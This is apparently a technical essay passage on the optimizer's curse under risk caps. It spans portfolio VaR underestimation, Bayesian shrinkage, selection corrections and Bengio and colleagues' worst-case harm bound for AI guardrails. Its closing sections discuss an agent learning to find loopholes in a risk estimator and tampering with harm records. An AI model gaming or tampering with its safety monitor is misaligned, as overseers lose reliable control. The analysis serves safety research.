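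For N assets, let Σ be the true covariance matrix, Σ̂ the estimate from T past returns, and α the list of expected returns. A portfolio with weights w has a true variance of w′Σw and an estimated variance of w′Σ̂w. The portfolio with the highest expected return for a given estimated volatility has weights proportional to Σ̂⁻¹α. If returns are normal and N and T are large, the averages over many samples are

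average estimated variance ≈ α′Σ⁻¹α / (1 − N/T),

average true variance ≈ α′Σ⁻¹α / (1 − N/T)³.

The true variance is therefore 1/(1 − N/T)² times the estimated one. Taking the square root gives

true volatility ≈ estimated volatility / (1 − N/T).

With 100 assets and 200 past returns, the true volatility is twice the estimate. Shepard's own example of 500 assets and four years of daily returns gives the same factor.

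The error enters twice, as the example of an investor seeking the lowest possible volatility shows. Choosing weights for N assets so that their past returns cancel out is like fitting a regression with about N coefficients to T data points. Some of the cancellation is luck, so the estimated variance is only about 1 − N/T times the lowest variance achievable with perfect knowledge, as El Karoui proves. Fitting the weights to past luck also raises the portfolio's true variance to about 1/(1 − N/T) times that minimum. With 100 assets and 200 past returns for each, the estimated variance is half the minimum and the true variance is double it, so the true variance is four times the estimate and the true volatility is twice the estimate.

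This also explains how optimized portfolios can be fairly good even though their risk estimates are poor. Pafka and Kondor, in *Noisy Covariance Matrices and Portfolio Optimization*, found that estimation noise typically makes the optimized portfolio no more than 5% to 15% riskier than the best one, and concluded that the noisy matrices are still useful. But by the formula, noise that raises the true volatility 15% above the best achievable also makes it 32% higher than estimated. Someone enforcing a risk limit has to deal with that underestimate, even if an investor choosing among portfolios might accept the extra 15%.

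### Scaling up to the limit

Suppose a fund has a volatility cap of 10% a year. Using 200 past returns, its optimizer finds a portfolio of 100 assets with an estimated volatility of 5% and a true volatility of about 10%. The manager borrows money to double every position, which raises the estimate to the cap and the true volatility to about 20%. In general, if a portfolio of N assets is chosen using T past returns and scaled up to the cap, its true volatility is about the cap divided by 1 − N/T.

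The effect on a VaR limit is larger. With normal returns, a 99% limit sets the loss threshold at 2.33 estimated standard deviations. If the true standard deviation is twice the estimate, that threshold is 1.16 true standard deviations, and losses exceed it on about 12% of days instead of 1%. Under a 99.9% limit, the same error raises the share of days from 0.1% to about 6%.

These are the results for 200 past returns when the estimated 99% VaR is exactly at the limit:

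| Assets | Return-seeking optimizer: true / estimated volatility | Days over the limit | Trader seeking the greatest underestimate: true / estimated volatility | Days over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.4% | 1.3 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 1.33 | 4% | 2.0 | 12% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 12% | 3.4 | 25% |
| 150 | 4.0 | 28% | 7.5 | 38% |

Only the ratio N/T matters, so the row for 50 assets also applies to 100 assets with 400 past returns. If there are as many assets as past returns, some portfolios have an estimated volatility of zero, and the limit doesn't restrict their size.

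A trader who knows the errors in the risk estimate does not always trade differently. If she only wants the highest expected return within the limit, her best portfolio has weights proportional to Σ̂⁻¹α, where Σ̂ is the estimated covariance matrix and α is the vector of expected returns. This holds even if she knows the true covariance matrix Σ perfectly, because the limit applies to the estimate. An honest trader could tell the bank about the problem, but one who only follows the rule chooses the same portfolio as a trader who doesn't know the errors. Knowing the errors does change a trader's portfolio if she wants the risk itself, perhaps because her bonus rewards it.

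The bank needs a larger correction for a trader who looks for the portfolio whose risk is most underestimated than for an optimizer that maximizes return. Suppose it doubles all its volatility estimates for portfolios of 100 assets with 200 past returns each. The optimizer's portfolio will then be at the intended limit on average, but the trader can still take 1.7 times the intended volatility.

### What the formula assumes

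Shepard's formula assumes that past and future returns are independent draws from the same normal distribution. It also assumes that the investor estimates the covariance matrix directly from past returns, sets expected returns before looking at that data, and faces few restrictions on the portfolio weights.

Real returns have heavier tails than the normal distribution, which makes the bias worse. Shepard suggests replacing T with 2T/(k − 1), where k is the kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that equals 3 for a normal distribution. If k is 6, 500 past returns count as only 200, and the factor for 100 assets rises from 1.25 to 2. El Karoui also finds that heavy tails increase the underestimation, and shows that two markets with the same average returns and covariances can produce quite different errors. Estimating the expected returns from the same data lowers the estimated risk further.

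### How well the corrections work

Shepard's correction multiplies the estimated volatility by 1/(1 − N/T), where N is the number of assets and T is the number of past returns. This is easy because the investor knows both numbers. A fund with a volatility cap can divide the cap by the same factor instead. In a simulation with 50 assets and 100 past returns, the uncorrected estimates were about half the true volatility, and the corrected ones were right on average.

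Shepard then tested the correction on large American stocks over the ten years to April 2009. The portfolios contained 10 to 100 stocks, with 1.5 to 4 days of past data per stock. Uncorrected risk forecasts were too low for the optimized portfolios in every case. Corrected forecasts for these portfolios were nearly as accurate as uncorrected forecasts for random portfolios of the same stocks. The comparison with random portfolios is good evidence that optimization caused the bias.

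Large investors usually estimate covariances from a smaller number of common factors, such as countries and industries, and the number of factors then replaces N. Shepard tested this with his company's global model and 156 weeks of returns. The uncorrected forecasts for optimized portfolios were only about half the true risk, while the corrected forecasts were as accurate as those for random portfolios. But even the forecasts for random portfolios were too low when markets became more volatile, as they did from late 2007, and the correction does not fix that error.

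El Karoui warns against measuring the bias with the bootstrap, a standard method that draws new samples from the original data. When N is a sizeable fraction of T, the bootstrap generally gives the wrong answer, even with large samples.

MacRae and Watkins propose a correction based on judgement instead. They split the covariance matrix into N uncorrelated portfolios, raise any implausibly low volatility to a minimum that an experienced person would believe, and rebuild the matrix. They tried this on 50 currencies with five years of monthly returns, so there were only 1.2 times as many months as currencies. The portfolio with the lowest estimated volatility held large amounts of French francs and Norwegian kroner, offset by bets against other European currencies. Its volatility was estimated at 0.26% but was 7.43% in later data, more than 25 times as high. The formula for the greatest possible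 underestimate gives a factor of only about 11 here, so sampling error with normal returns doesn't explain the whole gap.

MacRae and Watkins then reasoned that the currencies formed about four independent groups with a volatility of 10% each, so spreading money over all four would give a volatility of 10%/√4 = 5%. With 5% as the minimum estimate, the later volatility was only 1.5 times the estimate, and with 2% it was about four times. They already knew the later volatility when they presented these minimums, so the comparison illustrates the method but doesn't independently test it. A minimum prevents implausibly low estimates for any combination of assets, so it also limits traders who know the errors in the estimates. However, it makes the bank overestimate the risk of portfolios that really are well hedged. MacRae and Watkins also advise banks never to rely on VaR limits alone and to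 keep separate limits on what traders may hold.

### From trading losses to harm probabilities

The medicine distributor can exceed its cap for the same reason as the fund, without knowing about the errors or wanting the risk. Like traders who share a VaR model, several distributors using the same world model might all choose schedules that depend on one factory whose risk the model understates. Many hospitals would then have shortages at once.

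Shepard's correction factor is much harder to transfer. It depends on knowing the number of assets, N, and the number of past returns, T, and a world model that combines records, physical assumptions and expert opinion has no obvious equivalent of either. The factor also covers only sampling error, not model errors such as wrongly assuming that two suppliers fail independently.

Banks also find out about their mistakes sooner. A portfolio whose losses exceed a 99% VaR limit on 12% of days will do so about 30 times in a trading year, instead of two or three. A distributor whose schedule has a 12% risk of a shortage each winter gets only one observation a year. It has a 28% chance of seeing no shortage in ten years, during which its estimate of 1% would look correct.

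Shepard expects the bias to be larger when investors optimize against extreme losses instead of volatility, because extreme losses are rare and hard to estimate. Banks can compare their estimates with at least some recorded extreme losses, but the planner has no past cases to use when estimating the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

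## Shrinking the estimates toward a prior

Shepard's factor corrects one kind of error in one kind of portfolio. A more general remedy is to shrink every plan's estimate toward the typical risk of similar plans before comparing the estimates. To decide how far to shrink each one, the planner needs a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true risks of such plans before it sees any estimates. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the estimates into a *posterior* distribution, whose average is the expected true risk.

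In theory, the optimizer's curse disappears if the planner applies its cap to this expected risk, but the proof's premises are hard to meet.

### The argument from conditioning

Let D stand for everything that influences the planner's choice, including all the estimates and all the costs. For each plan k, let

r(k) = E[p(k) | D]

be the expected true risk given D. The planner chooses plan c by applying some rule to D, so anyone who knows D also knows which plan c is. Given D, the chosen plan is therefore one fixed plan, and

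E[p(c) | D] = r(c).

If the planner accepts only plans with r(k) ≤ ε, the right side never exceeds the cap. Averaging over every D that the planner might see gives E[p(c)] ≤ ε. This bound holds for any number of plans, any planner objective, and any correlation between the errors.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about disappointment, which holds the true values fixed and averages over possible estimates. Smith and Winkler point out that a decision maker knows the estimates and not the true values, and so should condition on the estimates. They recommend ranking options by their posterior means, and prove that the expected disappointment is then zero. If the true values are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the posterior mean is

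revised estimate = B × v̂ + (1 − B) × m,

where B is again the shrinkage factor τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Suppose three options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, and the errors have the same standard deviation. The highest estimate averages 1.20. B is 0.5, so the revised estimate averages 0.60, as does the chosen option's true value.

Shrinkage can also change the choice if some estimates are noisier than others. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of how many it holds. One label is exact and reads 50. The other nine have large random errors, and the highest reads 60. Each of those nine boxes holds 45 coins, so someone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

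### The correction for a 1% cap

The log-odds model from the discussion of excess risk shows how much shrinkage a cap can require. Suppose the medicine distributor's lean schedules have a typical true risk of 10%, and τ and σ are both 1. Schedules estimated at 1% then have an average true risk of 4.0%.

For the expected true risk to be 1%, the posterior mean of the log-odds must be −4.84. This is slightly below −4.60, the log-odds of 1%, because probability is a convex function of log-odds in this range. The posterior mean is then 2.64 below the typical value of −2.20. Since B is 0.5, the raw estimate must be twice as far below the typical value, at −7.48, which converts to a probability of 0.056%. The distributor should therefore reject any lean schedule with a raw estimate above about 0.06%.

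More accurate estimates need much less correction. The limit on the raw estimate is 0.49% when σ is 0.5 and 0.84% when σ is 0.25. A schedule of a familiar type might therefore pass with an estimate of 0.7%, while one of an unfamiliar type fails with an estimate of 0.1%.

The drawback is that the distributor rejects nearly all the lean schedules, including the safe ones. About one lean schedule in 120 has a true risk below 1%. With σ at 1, about one in 22 has a raw estimate below 1%, but only about one in 11,000 has a raw estimate below 0.056%. The distributor will usually have to pay for larger reserves.

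The correction also controls only the average risk. Among schedules with an expected risk of exactly 1%, about 37% have a true risk above the cap. To reduce this share to 5%, the distributor could require a posterior probability of at least 95% that the true risk is under the cap. The same conditioning argument applies to this rule, but the rule lowers the limit on the raw estimate to about 0.009%.

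### Dawid's selection paradox

A Bayesian's posterior distribution for a treatment is the same whether they picked the treatment in advance or because it had the best results. Many statisticians find this hard to accept. Frequentists judge a method by how it performs over repeated experiments, so they generally adjust for the selection. The statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to this conflict in 1994.

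*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) illustrates this with laboratory tests of drug compounds. The true effects have mean zero and variance one, and the measurement errors have a variance of four, so B is 0.2. Senn simulated 1,000 tests of ten compounds each. In half of them he recorded one compound at random, and in the other half he recorded the one with the highest measurement. He then fitted a line to each group to predict the true effect from the measurement. The slopes were 0.19 and 0.20. A measurement of 3 implies a true effect of about 0.6, even if it was the highest of ten.

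This is because the prior already describes the whole population of compounds, so the results for nine compounds add no information about a tenth. Dawid saw nothing illogical in this, but thought that people who dislike the conclusion should reconsider priors that treat so much as known.

Senn responds by using a hierarchical prior, in which compounds belong to a class and the average effect of the class is uncertain. The other compounds' results then matter because they give information about the class. In another of his examples, the error variance is half the prior variance, the highest measurement is 3 and the others average 1. The simple prior gives an expected effect of 2 for the compound with the highest measurement, however many others there are. If all compounds in a class have the same true effect, the hierarchical prior gives 1.6 with two compounds, 1.3 with five and 1.0 with a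 hundred. If most of the variation lies within classes, the result can be slightly above 2, because the other measurements are evidence that the class is better than average.

The hierarchical calculation still makes no adjustment for selection. Given all the measurements, the answer for a compound that measured 3 is the same whether or not 3 was the highest. Dawid's observation therefore still holds, but the planner has to choose a prior that lets it learn from the rest of the list. If a hundred similar lean schedules have estimates around 20% and one has an estimate of 0.05%, the other estimates are good evidence that the 0.05% is wrong.

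### When the prior is wrong

The proof averages over the planner's own prior. It would hold even for an absurd prior, but would then show only that the planner doesn't expect to be disappointed. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the decision maker averages over one distribution when calculating the estimates, but the actual outcomes may follow a different distribution. People who know little tend to choose priors that are too wide, which leaves some of the bias in place.

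Suppose the correct model for lean schedules is still a typical risk of 10% with both standard deviations at 1, but the distributor assumes something else. It applies the correction and accepts a schedule right at its limit:

| What the distributor assumes | Highest raw estimate it accepts | Average true risk at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| The correct model | 0.06% | 1.0% |
| True risks vary twice as much (τ = 2) | 0.34% | 2.4% |
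| Errors are half as large (σ = 0.5) | 0.49% | 2.9% |
| Typical risk is 1% | 0.62% | 3.2% |
| No correction | 1% | 4.0% |
| Typical risk is 0.1% | 5.9% | 9.2% |

With the last prior, the correction more than doubles the risk, because the distributor assumes that lean schedules are very safe and so treats even an estimate of 5% as mostly error. This is an easy mistake, since a prior fitted to the full list can have a typical risk of 0.1% even when the cheap schedules are far riskier. A prior that is too pessimistic errs in the other direction and costs money.

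### Information and computation

The stated risk must also account for everything that guided the choice. In the earlier example of suppliers that share a factory, shrinking each estimate by itself would not have helped, because the price revealed a danger that the estimate left out.

A second simulation by Senn shows the same failure when the formula ignores the other measurements on the list. He drew the compounds from classes, with half the variation in true effects between classes and half within them, and again fitted lines to random and selected compounds. This time the two lines were quite different. In that setup, the highest of ten measurements averages about 3.3. A formula that uses only this measurement, and ignores the other nine involved in the selection, predicts a true effect of 0.65, but the real average is 0.36.

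The problem is worse when one party estimates the risk and another chooses the option. A bank that shrinks its VaR estimates perfectly, given past returns, is still exposed to a trader who has heard that a government will abandon its currency peg. The trader's choice depends on information that isn't in the bank's calculation, so the proof does not apply.

Finally, the planner has to calculate r(k) exactly. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that adjusted estimates are still estimates, so the planner faces the same problem again. The objection fails if the adjusted figures are exact conditional averages, but it holds if they contain computing errors, because the planner will favor plans whose expected risk came out too low. For example, with a thousand equally reliable hauliers, a distributor whose only remaining error was a computing error of 0.25 on the logarithmic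 scale would again have a true risk of about 2.2% under its 1% cap. The distributor could treat the computed figures as noisy data and shrink them too, but it would then need to know how large the computing errors were.

### Learning the prior from past cases

*Empirical Bayes* methods estimate the prior from a large collection of similar cases. Suppose the distributor has old estimates for 400 lean schedules, and their log-odds have a mean of −2.20 and a variance of 2. That variance is τ² + σ², so if the distributor knows that σ is 1, it can subtract σ² and conclude that τ is also 1.

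But the distributor has to estimate σ. For sampling error, it can calculate σ from the number of simulated runs. For model error, it needs to compare estimates with outcomes, because a variance of 2 among the estimates would fit small errors and large true differences as well as the reverse. The low estimates matter most, but they are the hardest to check because shortages are rare. About 18 of the 400 schedules would have estimates below 1%, and if each was used for one winter, the distributor should expect less than one shortage among them, so it could hardly tell whether those estimates were right.

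In *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, Senn (2012) similarly argues that a researcher would need dozens of known drug effects, and perhaps thousands, to show that true effects follow a particular normal distribution. Choosing a wide prior means assuming a very precise distribution of effects across all drugs, although the prior looks modest because it leaves the effect of any one drug uncertain. For a 1% cap, the exact shape of the prior matters a great deal, because a raw estimate of 0.056% lies 3.7 standard deviations below the typical estimate.

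*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) simulated selecting neighborhoods with high estimated economic mobility in the 50 largest American commuting zones. The simulation resembled a program in which housing authorities in Seattle and King County encouraged families with housing vouchers to move to such neighborhoods. The uncorrected estimates for the selected neighborhoods were badly biased in many zones. The usual empirical Bayes correction, which assumes a normal prior, reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The correction works fully only if the distribution of true effects matches the assumed prior.

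*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian analysis is arguably more sensitive to the prior when there is selection. It proposes varying the amount of shrinkage between online experiments, so that a wrong assumption about the whole population does less damage.

### Correcting for selection without a prior

Andrews and colleagues developed another method that needs no prior. Suppose two treatments have measured effects of 2 and 1, with independent normal errors of standard deviation one. Given that the first treatment won and the second measured 1, the first measurement must have been above 1, so it follows a normal distribution cut off below 1. The method estimates the first treatment's true effect as the value that would make 2 the median of this truncated distribution, which is about 1.7. Over many experiments in which the same treatment wins,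 the corrected estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, whatever the true effects are.

The correction is close to zero when the winner is far ahead, but it can be very large when the two are nearly tied. With measurements of 2 and 1.9, for example, the corrected estimate is about −4.8. Andrews and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid method, which first builds a wide interval that allows for every treatment that might have won, then uses it to limit the correction. The hybrid performs much better on average, but no longer guarantees accuracy for each possible winner separately.

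Their approach extends to other selection rules, such as requiring an option to pass a test. Suppose the distributor knows all costs exactly, and its risk estimates have independent normal errors of 0.4 percentage points. A schedule passes only if its estimate is below 1%, so the distribution of passing estimates is cut off at 1%. The correction then raises an estimate of 0.5% to 0.57%, 0.8% to 1.2%, and 0.95% to 3.1%. As the estimate approaches the cap, the corrected risk rises without limit, because a schedule that barely passed could be almost arbitrarily bad. A binding cap tends to lead to the choice of schedules that barely pass, so this method often gives the planner little more than a warning.

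Berman and colleagues found in simulations that no correction was best for every purpose. Correcting the winner's estimate was worthwhile when treatments were similar but not when they differed widely. To predict the winner's performance when treatments are similar, the researchers recommend *cross-fitting*, which uses different parts of the data to choose the winner and to evaluate it. Corrections also make estimates more variable, sometimes so much that the manager can no longer tell whether the winner beats the existing treatment. The hybrid method was stable in the simulations, but its confidence intervals were too wide.

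Berman and colleagues recommend that a manager who only wants to pick the best treatment use the uncorrected estimates. This advice doesn't apply to a planner with a risk cap, who also uses the estimate to decide whether a plan is acceptable.

### Harms that have never occurred

Both methods have little data to use when nobody has observed the harm. Suppose a schedule has gone sixty winters without a shortage, and the distributor has no other information. A uniform prior, which treats every risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely, gives an expected risk of 1/62, or 1.6%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice in this situation, gives 0.5/61, or 0.8%. The schedule therefore fails a 1% cap under the uniform prior and passes under the Jeffreys prior, and the distributor can't tell from the sixty winters which prior to use.

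For an unprecedented catastrophe, empirical Bayes would have to borrow a prior from other events, such as near misses or less severe accidents. That may be reasonable, but the planner must judge which events are similar enough and can't check that judgement against outcomes. The method of Andrews and colleagues avoids the prior but assumes that the planner knows how large the errors in its estimates are. A planner can know this for simulated runs of a given world model, but not for the world model's own mistakes about something that has never happened.

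### The objection from deep uncertainty

In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), Christian Smith, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, accepts that Bayesian methods are correct in principle but argues that the proposed corrections are often unrealistic because nobody has a well-grounded prior. He thinks that turning poorly understood uncertainty into precise probabilities replaces a messy problem with a tidy one and creates more problems than it solves. One of his examples is treating children who have light infections of certain intestinal worms. The case for treatment is extrapolated, using many discounts and assumptions, from a study of a place with much heavier infections and additional species of worm. Smith doubts that even careful people can do this reliably.

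Critics commenting on Christian Smith's essay replied that a decision maker can always specify a prior, and that no system of reasoning avoids unproven assumptions. This is a strong reply to someone who would use the raw estimates instead, because a planner that applies its cap directly to p̂ behaves as though B were 1. That would mean its model makes no errors, which is harder to defend than most priors. But the reply doesn't make any particular prior trustworthy, and Smith answered that in many situations it is very hard to defend one prior over another.

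Other critics said that Smith's alternatives suffer from the same curse. He suggests favoring options that look good under several models, but searching many options for one that does also selects for luck. One commenter mentioned a "satisficer's curse", which affects people who accept options that meet a threshold, as a capped planner does. Smith later agreed that informal thinking from several perspectives doesn't remove the problem, but still thought it probably helped.

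One critic also argued that the curse is harmless when all the options are equally poorly understood, because shrinking every estimate by the same proportion leaves their order unchanged. That may answer Smith's worry about ranking charities, but it fails under a risk cap, which limits the probability of harm itself. A prior can preserve the order of the estimates and still leave the probabilities wrong. The objection from deep uncertainty is therefore more serious for a planner under a risk cap than for the charity evaluators it was aimed at.

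Another commenter proposed checking how sensitive the conclusion is to the prior, and favoring options that look good under almost every reasonable one. With the priors in the table, the planner would accept only schedules with a raw estimate below 0.06%, the strictest limit any of them sets. Adding a more pessimistic prior would lower the limit, so the planner still has to decide which priors are reasonable.

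## Bounding risk by the worst plausible world model

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare whole world models, which they call theories, rather than several priors. They keep every theory that is still plausible given the data and judge each plan by the highest probability of harm that any of those theories gives it.

They explain the idea with a committee in which each member has a different theory of the world, all the theories fit the data equally well, and one unknown member is right. The average of the members' estimates of harm may be lower than the right member's estimate, but the highest estimate can't be. In practice some theories fit the data much better than others, so the committee needs a rule for whom to ignore.

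### Which theories count as plausible

The planner starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it with Bayes' rule as data arrive. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable. If w(n) is the posterior probability of the nth theory, the planner keeps that theory when

w(n) ≥ α × (w(1) + w(2) + … + w(n)),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the planner sets in advance. A small α keeps many theories, and an α of 1 keeps only the most probable one. The theorem, which is Proposition 4.5 in the paper, requires

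α < δ × prior probability of the true theory.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of every plan at every time is no higher than the highest risk that any kept theory gives it.

Suppose the medicine distributor has two theories about its main and backup suppliers. Either the suppliers fail independently, and both fail in 1% of winters, or they share a factory, and both fail in 10%. The distributor gives each theory a prior probability of 50%. It has recorded only whether both suppliers failed, which has not happened in twenty winters. The shared-factory theory then has a posterior probability of 13%, and averaging over the theories gives a risk of 2.2%. With δ at 0.05, α must be below 0.025. If it is 0.02, the distributor keeps both theories, so the bound is 10%.

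After 41 winters without a double failure, the probability of the shared-factory theory falls below 2% and the distributor drops it. The bound is then 1%, while the average is still 1.2%. The bound can be less cautious than the average because it excludes dropped theories.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for data that are independent draws from one fixed distribution. With such data, the true theory eventually becomes and remains the most probable. From then on, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and estimated harm gives a harm estimate at least as high as the true theory's. Unlike Proposition 4.5, this version requires independent data, which a planner that learns from its own actions doesn't collect, and it holds only after a point that the planner can't identify.

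### Why the true theory rarely drops out

The bound can fail only if the planner drops the true theory, and the planner drops a theory only when the data make it look very improbable. The true theory rarely generates data that make it look that improbable.

Let f(D) be the probability of the data D under the true theory, and let m(D) be the average probability of D under all the theories, weighted by the prior. By Bayes' rule,

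posterior of the true theory = prior of the true theory × f(D) / m(D).

The posterior is less than δ times the prior only if f(D) < δ × m(D). Over all the datasets for which this holds, m(D) sums to at most 1, so f(D) sums to less than δ. Such misleading data therefore occur with probability below δ.

This argument covers a single moment, but the planner keeps collecting data and could be misled at any time. The paper therefore considers the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior and shows that, on average, it never increases. The paper compares this reciprocal to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, an investor could profit on average by buying at the start and selling if that happened. So the chance must be 5% or less. This limit, an instance of Ville's inequality, also applies to the chance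 that the true theory's posterior ever falls to a twentieth of its prior.

If the posterior never falls that far, it always stays above α, and the planner always keeps the true theory.

### Why searching for plans doesn't weaken the bound

The proof shows that the true theory is probably among those the planner keeps, whatever plans are being compared. If it is, the bound holds for every plan at once, so the distributor can compare ten thousand schedules or ten billion and choose any of them without making the bound less reliable.

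Separate guarantees for each plan don't have this property. If each of ten thousand schedules had its own risk limit with a 5% chance of being too low, about 500 limits would be too low, and the search would tend to find them. With the harm bound, there is at least a 95% chance that no limit is too low. Otherwise, many may be too low together, and the search can exploit the errors.

Averaging over theories also gives unbiased estimates after selection, as the argument from conditioning showed, but only on average over the planner's own prior. The harm bound is less sensitive to the prior. If the distributor had started with a 5% probability for the shared-factory theory instead of 50%, the average after twenty winters would be 1.07% instead of 2.2%. With α at 0.002, the bound would be 10% either way. The planner only needs a prior that gives the true theory a probability above α/δ.

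The true risk of the chosen plan is at most ε when the bound holds but could be as high as 100% when it fails, so the average true risk is guaranteed only to be below ε + δ. With a 1% cap and a δ of 5%, that limit is 6%. To keep the average near 1%, a planner needs a δ of perhaps 0.1%, which makes the largest permitted α fifty times smaller.

Distributionally robust optimization is a non-Bayesian relative of this method, which plans for the worst probability distribution within some distance of the data.

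### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and learns about their rewards from the results. Each of the ten arms has a known list of ten features that are either on or off. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features are valuable. An arm's average reward is the number of valuable features it has, and each actual reward adds normal noise with a standard deviation of one. The agent starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally probable theories, one for each possible hidden list.

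The bandit explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, which ends the episode. The threshold is about 4, the best arm's average reward in a typical episode. This setup represents cases where what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. The agent chooses arms at random for up to 25 steps, favouring those with higher expected rewards. A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated probability of explosion is above a cap, and the episode also ends if all ten arms are blocked.

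They ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail and several caps, the loosest of which was 10%:

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the true theory | Almost none with a strict cap, many at 10% | Generally higher than with averaging at looser caps |
| Averages over theories | None with a strict cap, frequent with a looser one | Generally lower than with the true theory at looser caps |
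| Worst plausible theory, α near 0 | Few, even with a looser cap | Low, because it forbids almost everything |
| Worst plausible theory, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early deaths start to reduce it |

At mid-range values of α, the worst-case guardrail performed much like averaging, and sometimes had both more deaths and less reward. Even the guardrail that used the true theory had many deaths at a 10% cap, because the cap applies to each action separately. Twenty-five actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

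The theorem requires a very small α because the true theory has a prior probability of only 1/1,024. For a δ of 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At the start of an episode the guardrail then keeps all 1,024 theories, and the most pessimistic is the one in which every feature is valuable. Under that theory, a typical arm with five features switched on has an average reward of 5 and roughly an 80% chance of exploding, compared with roughly 15% when the agent averages over the theories.

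With a cap of 10%, this guardrail accepts only arms with at most two features switched on. In about 57% of episodes no arm qualifies, so the episode ends before the agent acts. Averaging would accept at least one arm in about 99% of episodes. With a cap of 1%, the worst-case guardrail would end about 90% of episodes at the start.

### Overestimates that hide underestimates

A larger α makes the guardrail more useful, and a separate test initially suggested that it reduces safety only slightly. The agent chose arms uniformly at random for 10,000 episodes, without guardrails or explosions, while the researchers recorded how often the bound was at least as high as the true risk. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, so it guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. At larger values of α, the actual frequency was well above this minimum.

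However, for arms with a true explosion risk of 50%, the bound was usually too low when α was large. The good overall frequency came from less dangerous arms, whose risk the guardrail overestimated. A likely reason is that a large α keeps only one or a few theories, and when these are wrong, they tend to make every arm look more typical than it is, which overstates the risk of safe arms and understates the risk of dangerous ones.

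These errors matter more than their overall frequency suggests, because the arms with the highest rewards are also the most likely to explode, and an agent that seeks rewards will prefer them. Good results for random choices therefore don't show that an optimizer's choice is safe. The same limitation applies to the margins that Thind and colleagues measured on random inputs. The errors don't contradict the theorem, because it doesn't apply when α is this large.

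### The price of caution

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. The researchers suggest letting the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour, but they have no general limit on how much useful activity the bound would prevent.

More data usually help by ruling out pessimistic theories, as in the two-supplier example. But the distributor needed 41 winters to rule out one theory about a risk of 10%. Theories that differ only in their predictions about much rarer events take correspondingly longer to tell apart. If they differ only in their predictions about plans nobody has tried, no data can tell them apart.

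The method also assumes that rejecting every plan is safe. In the bandit, doing so only ends the episode. If the distributor rejected every schedule, the hospitals would have no medicines, so the distributor would have to compare each schedule with the least harmful alternative.

### If the true theory is missing

The theorem does not apply if the true theory has a prior probability of zero. Bengio and colleagues show that Bayesian updating can then behave badly. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories considered are that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time. A lead of ten heads makes the odds almost 5,000 to 1 in favour of the first theory, and a lead of ten tails does the same for the second. As the tosses continue, each theory will seem nearly certain infinitely many times. If heads mean harm, the planner will sometimes keep only the second theory,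 and the bound will be 30% when the true risk is 50%.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique posted on an online forum, argues that this condition begs the question. To know that the true theory is on the list, someone would have to check that the system can model the world well enough wherever harm might occur, which is the problem the guarantee was meant to solve. The critique still calls the theorem a real advance because the theorem makes clear what remains to be proved.

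The criticism is right about the theorem, although a false theory can still give a valid limit if it overestimates the risk of the chosen plan. The danger is an error that all the theories share. If every theory on the distributor's list wrongly treats suppliers as independent, taking the worst of them doesn't correct that error.

One reply is to make the list enormous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) still assumes that a correct model is on the list, but allows models of any length written in natural language, mathematics and computer code. They argue that these can express every known scientific model. This makes it more plausible that the list contains the truth, but it complicates the worst-case bound because their prior gives exponentially less weight to longer descriptions. If each extra bit halves the prior, a true theory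 that takes 100 bits to write has a prior of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and for a δ of 0.05, α must be below about 4 × 10⁻³². The planner would then keep almost any theory of similar length that the data hadn't flatly contradicted, including some in which ordinary deliveries cause disasters.

The 2024 paper suggests an alternative: deriving bounds from partial theories, much as cautious people imagine what could go wrong. A planner might then not need one theory that is right about everything, but nobody has yet proved such a bound.

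### Approximation and loopholes

A computer can update all 1,024 theories in the bandit exactly, but it can only approximate the posterior for a realistic world model. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio proposes training neural networks to do this. He sees an advantage in this approach because more computing power brings the estimates closer to the true posterior, even without more data. AI systems might then become safer as computers improve.

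The worst-case bound is harder to approximate than the posterior, because the planner must also find the most pessimistic theory among those it keeps. If it overlooks that theory, the bound is too low, and as with other computing errors, the planner will tend to favour the plans affected. The guarantee that selection can't weaken the bound holds only if the bound is calculated exactly.

Bengio and colleagues themselves ask how to ensure that the agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator, and they leave the question open. Exploiting these loopholes is a more serious form of the optimizer's curse, because an agent that learns which proposals get through can search for the estimator's errors systematically instead of finding them by chance.

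They have a partial answer for one loophole, tampering with the records of harm. Suppose one theory predicts actual shortages and another predicts recorded shortages. As long as the records are accurate, the data can't distinguish the two. With a small enough α, the planner keeps both, and if the first theory counts tampering as harm, the planner will avoid plans that involve it. But if the records ever fail, the new data will fit the second theory better, and the planner may quickly drop the first, even though it is the true one.

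### LawZero's later design

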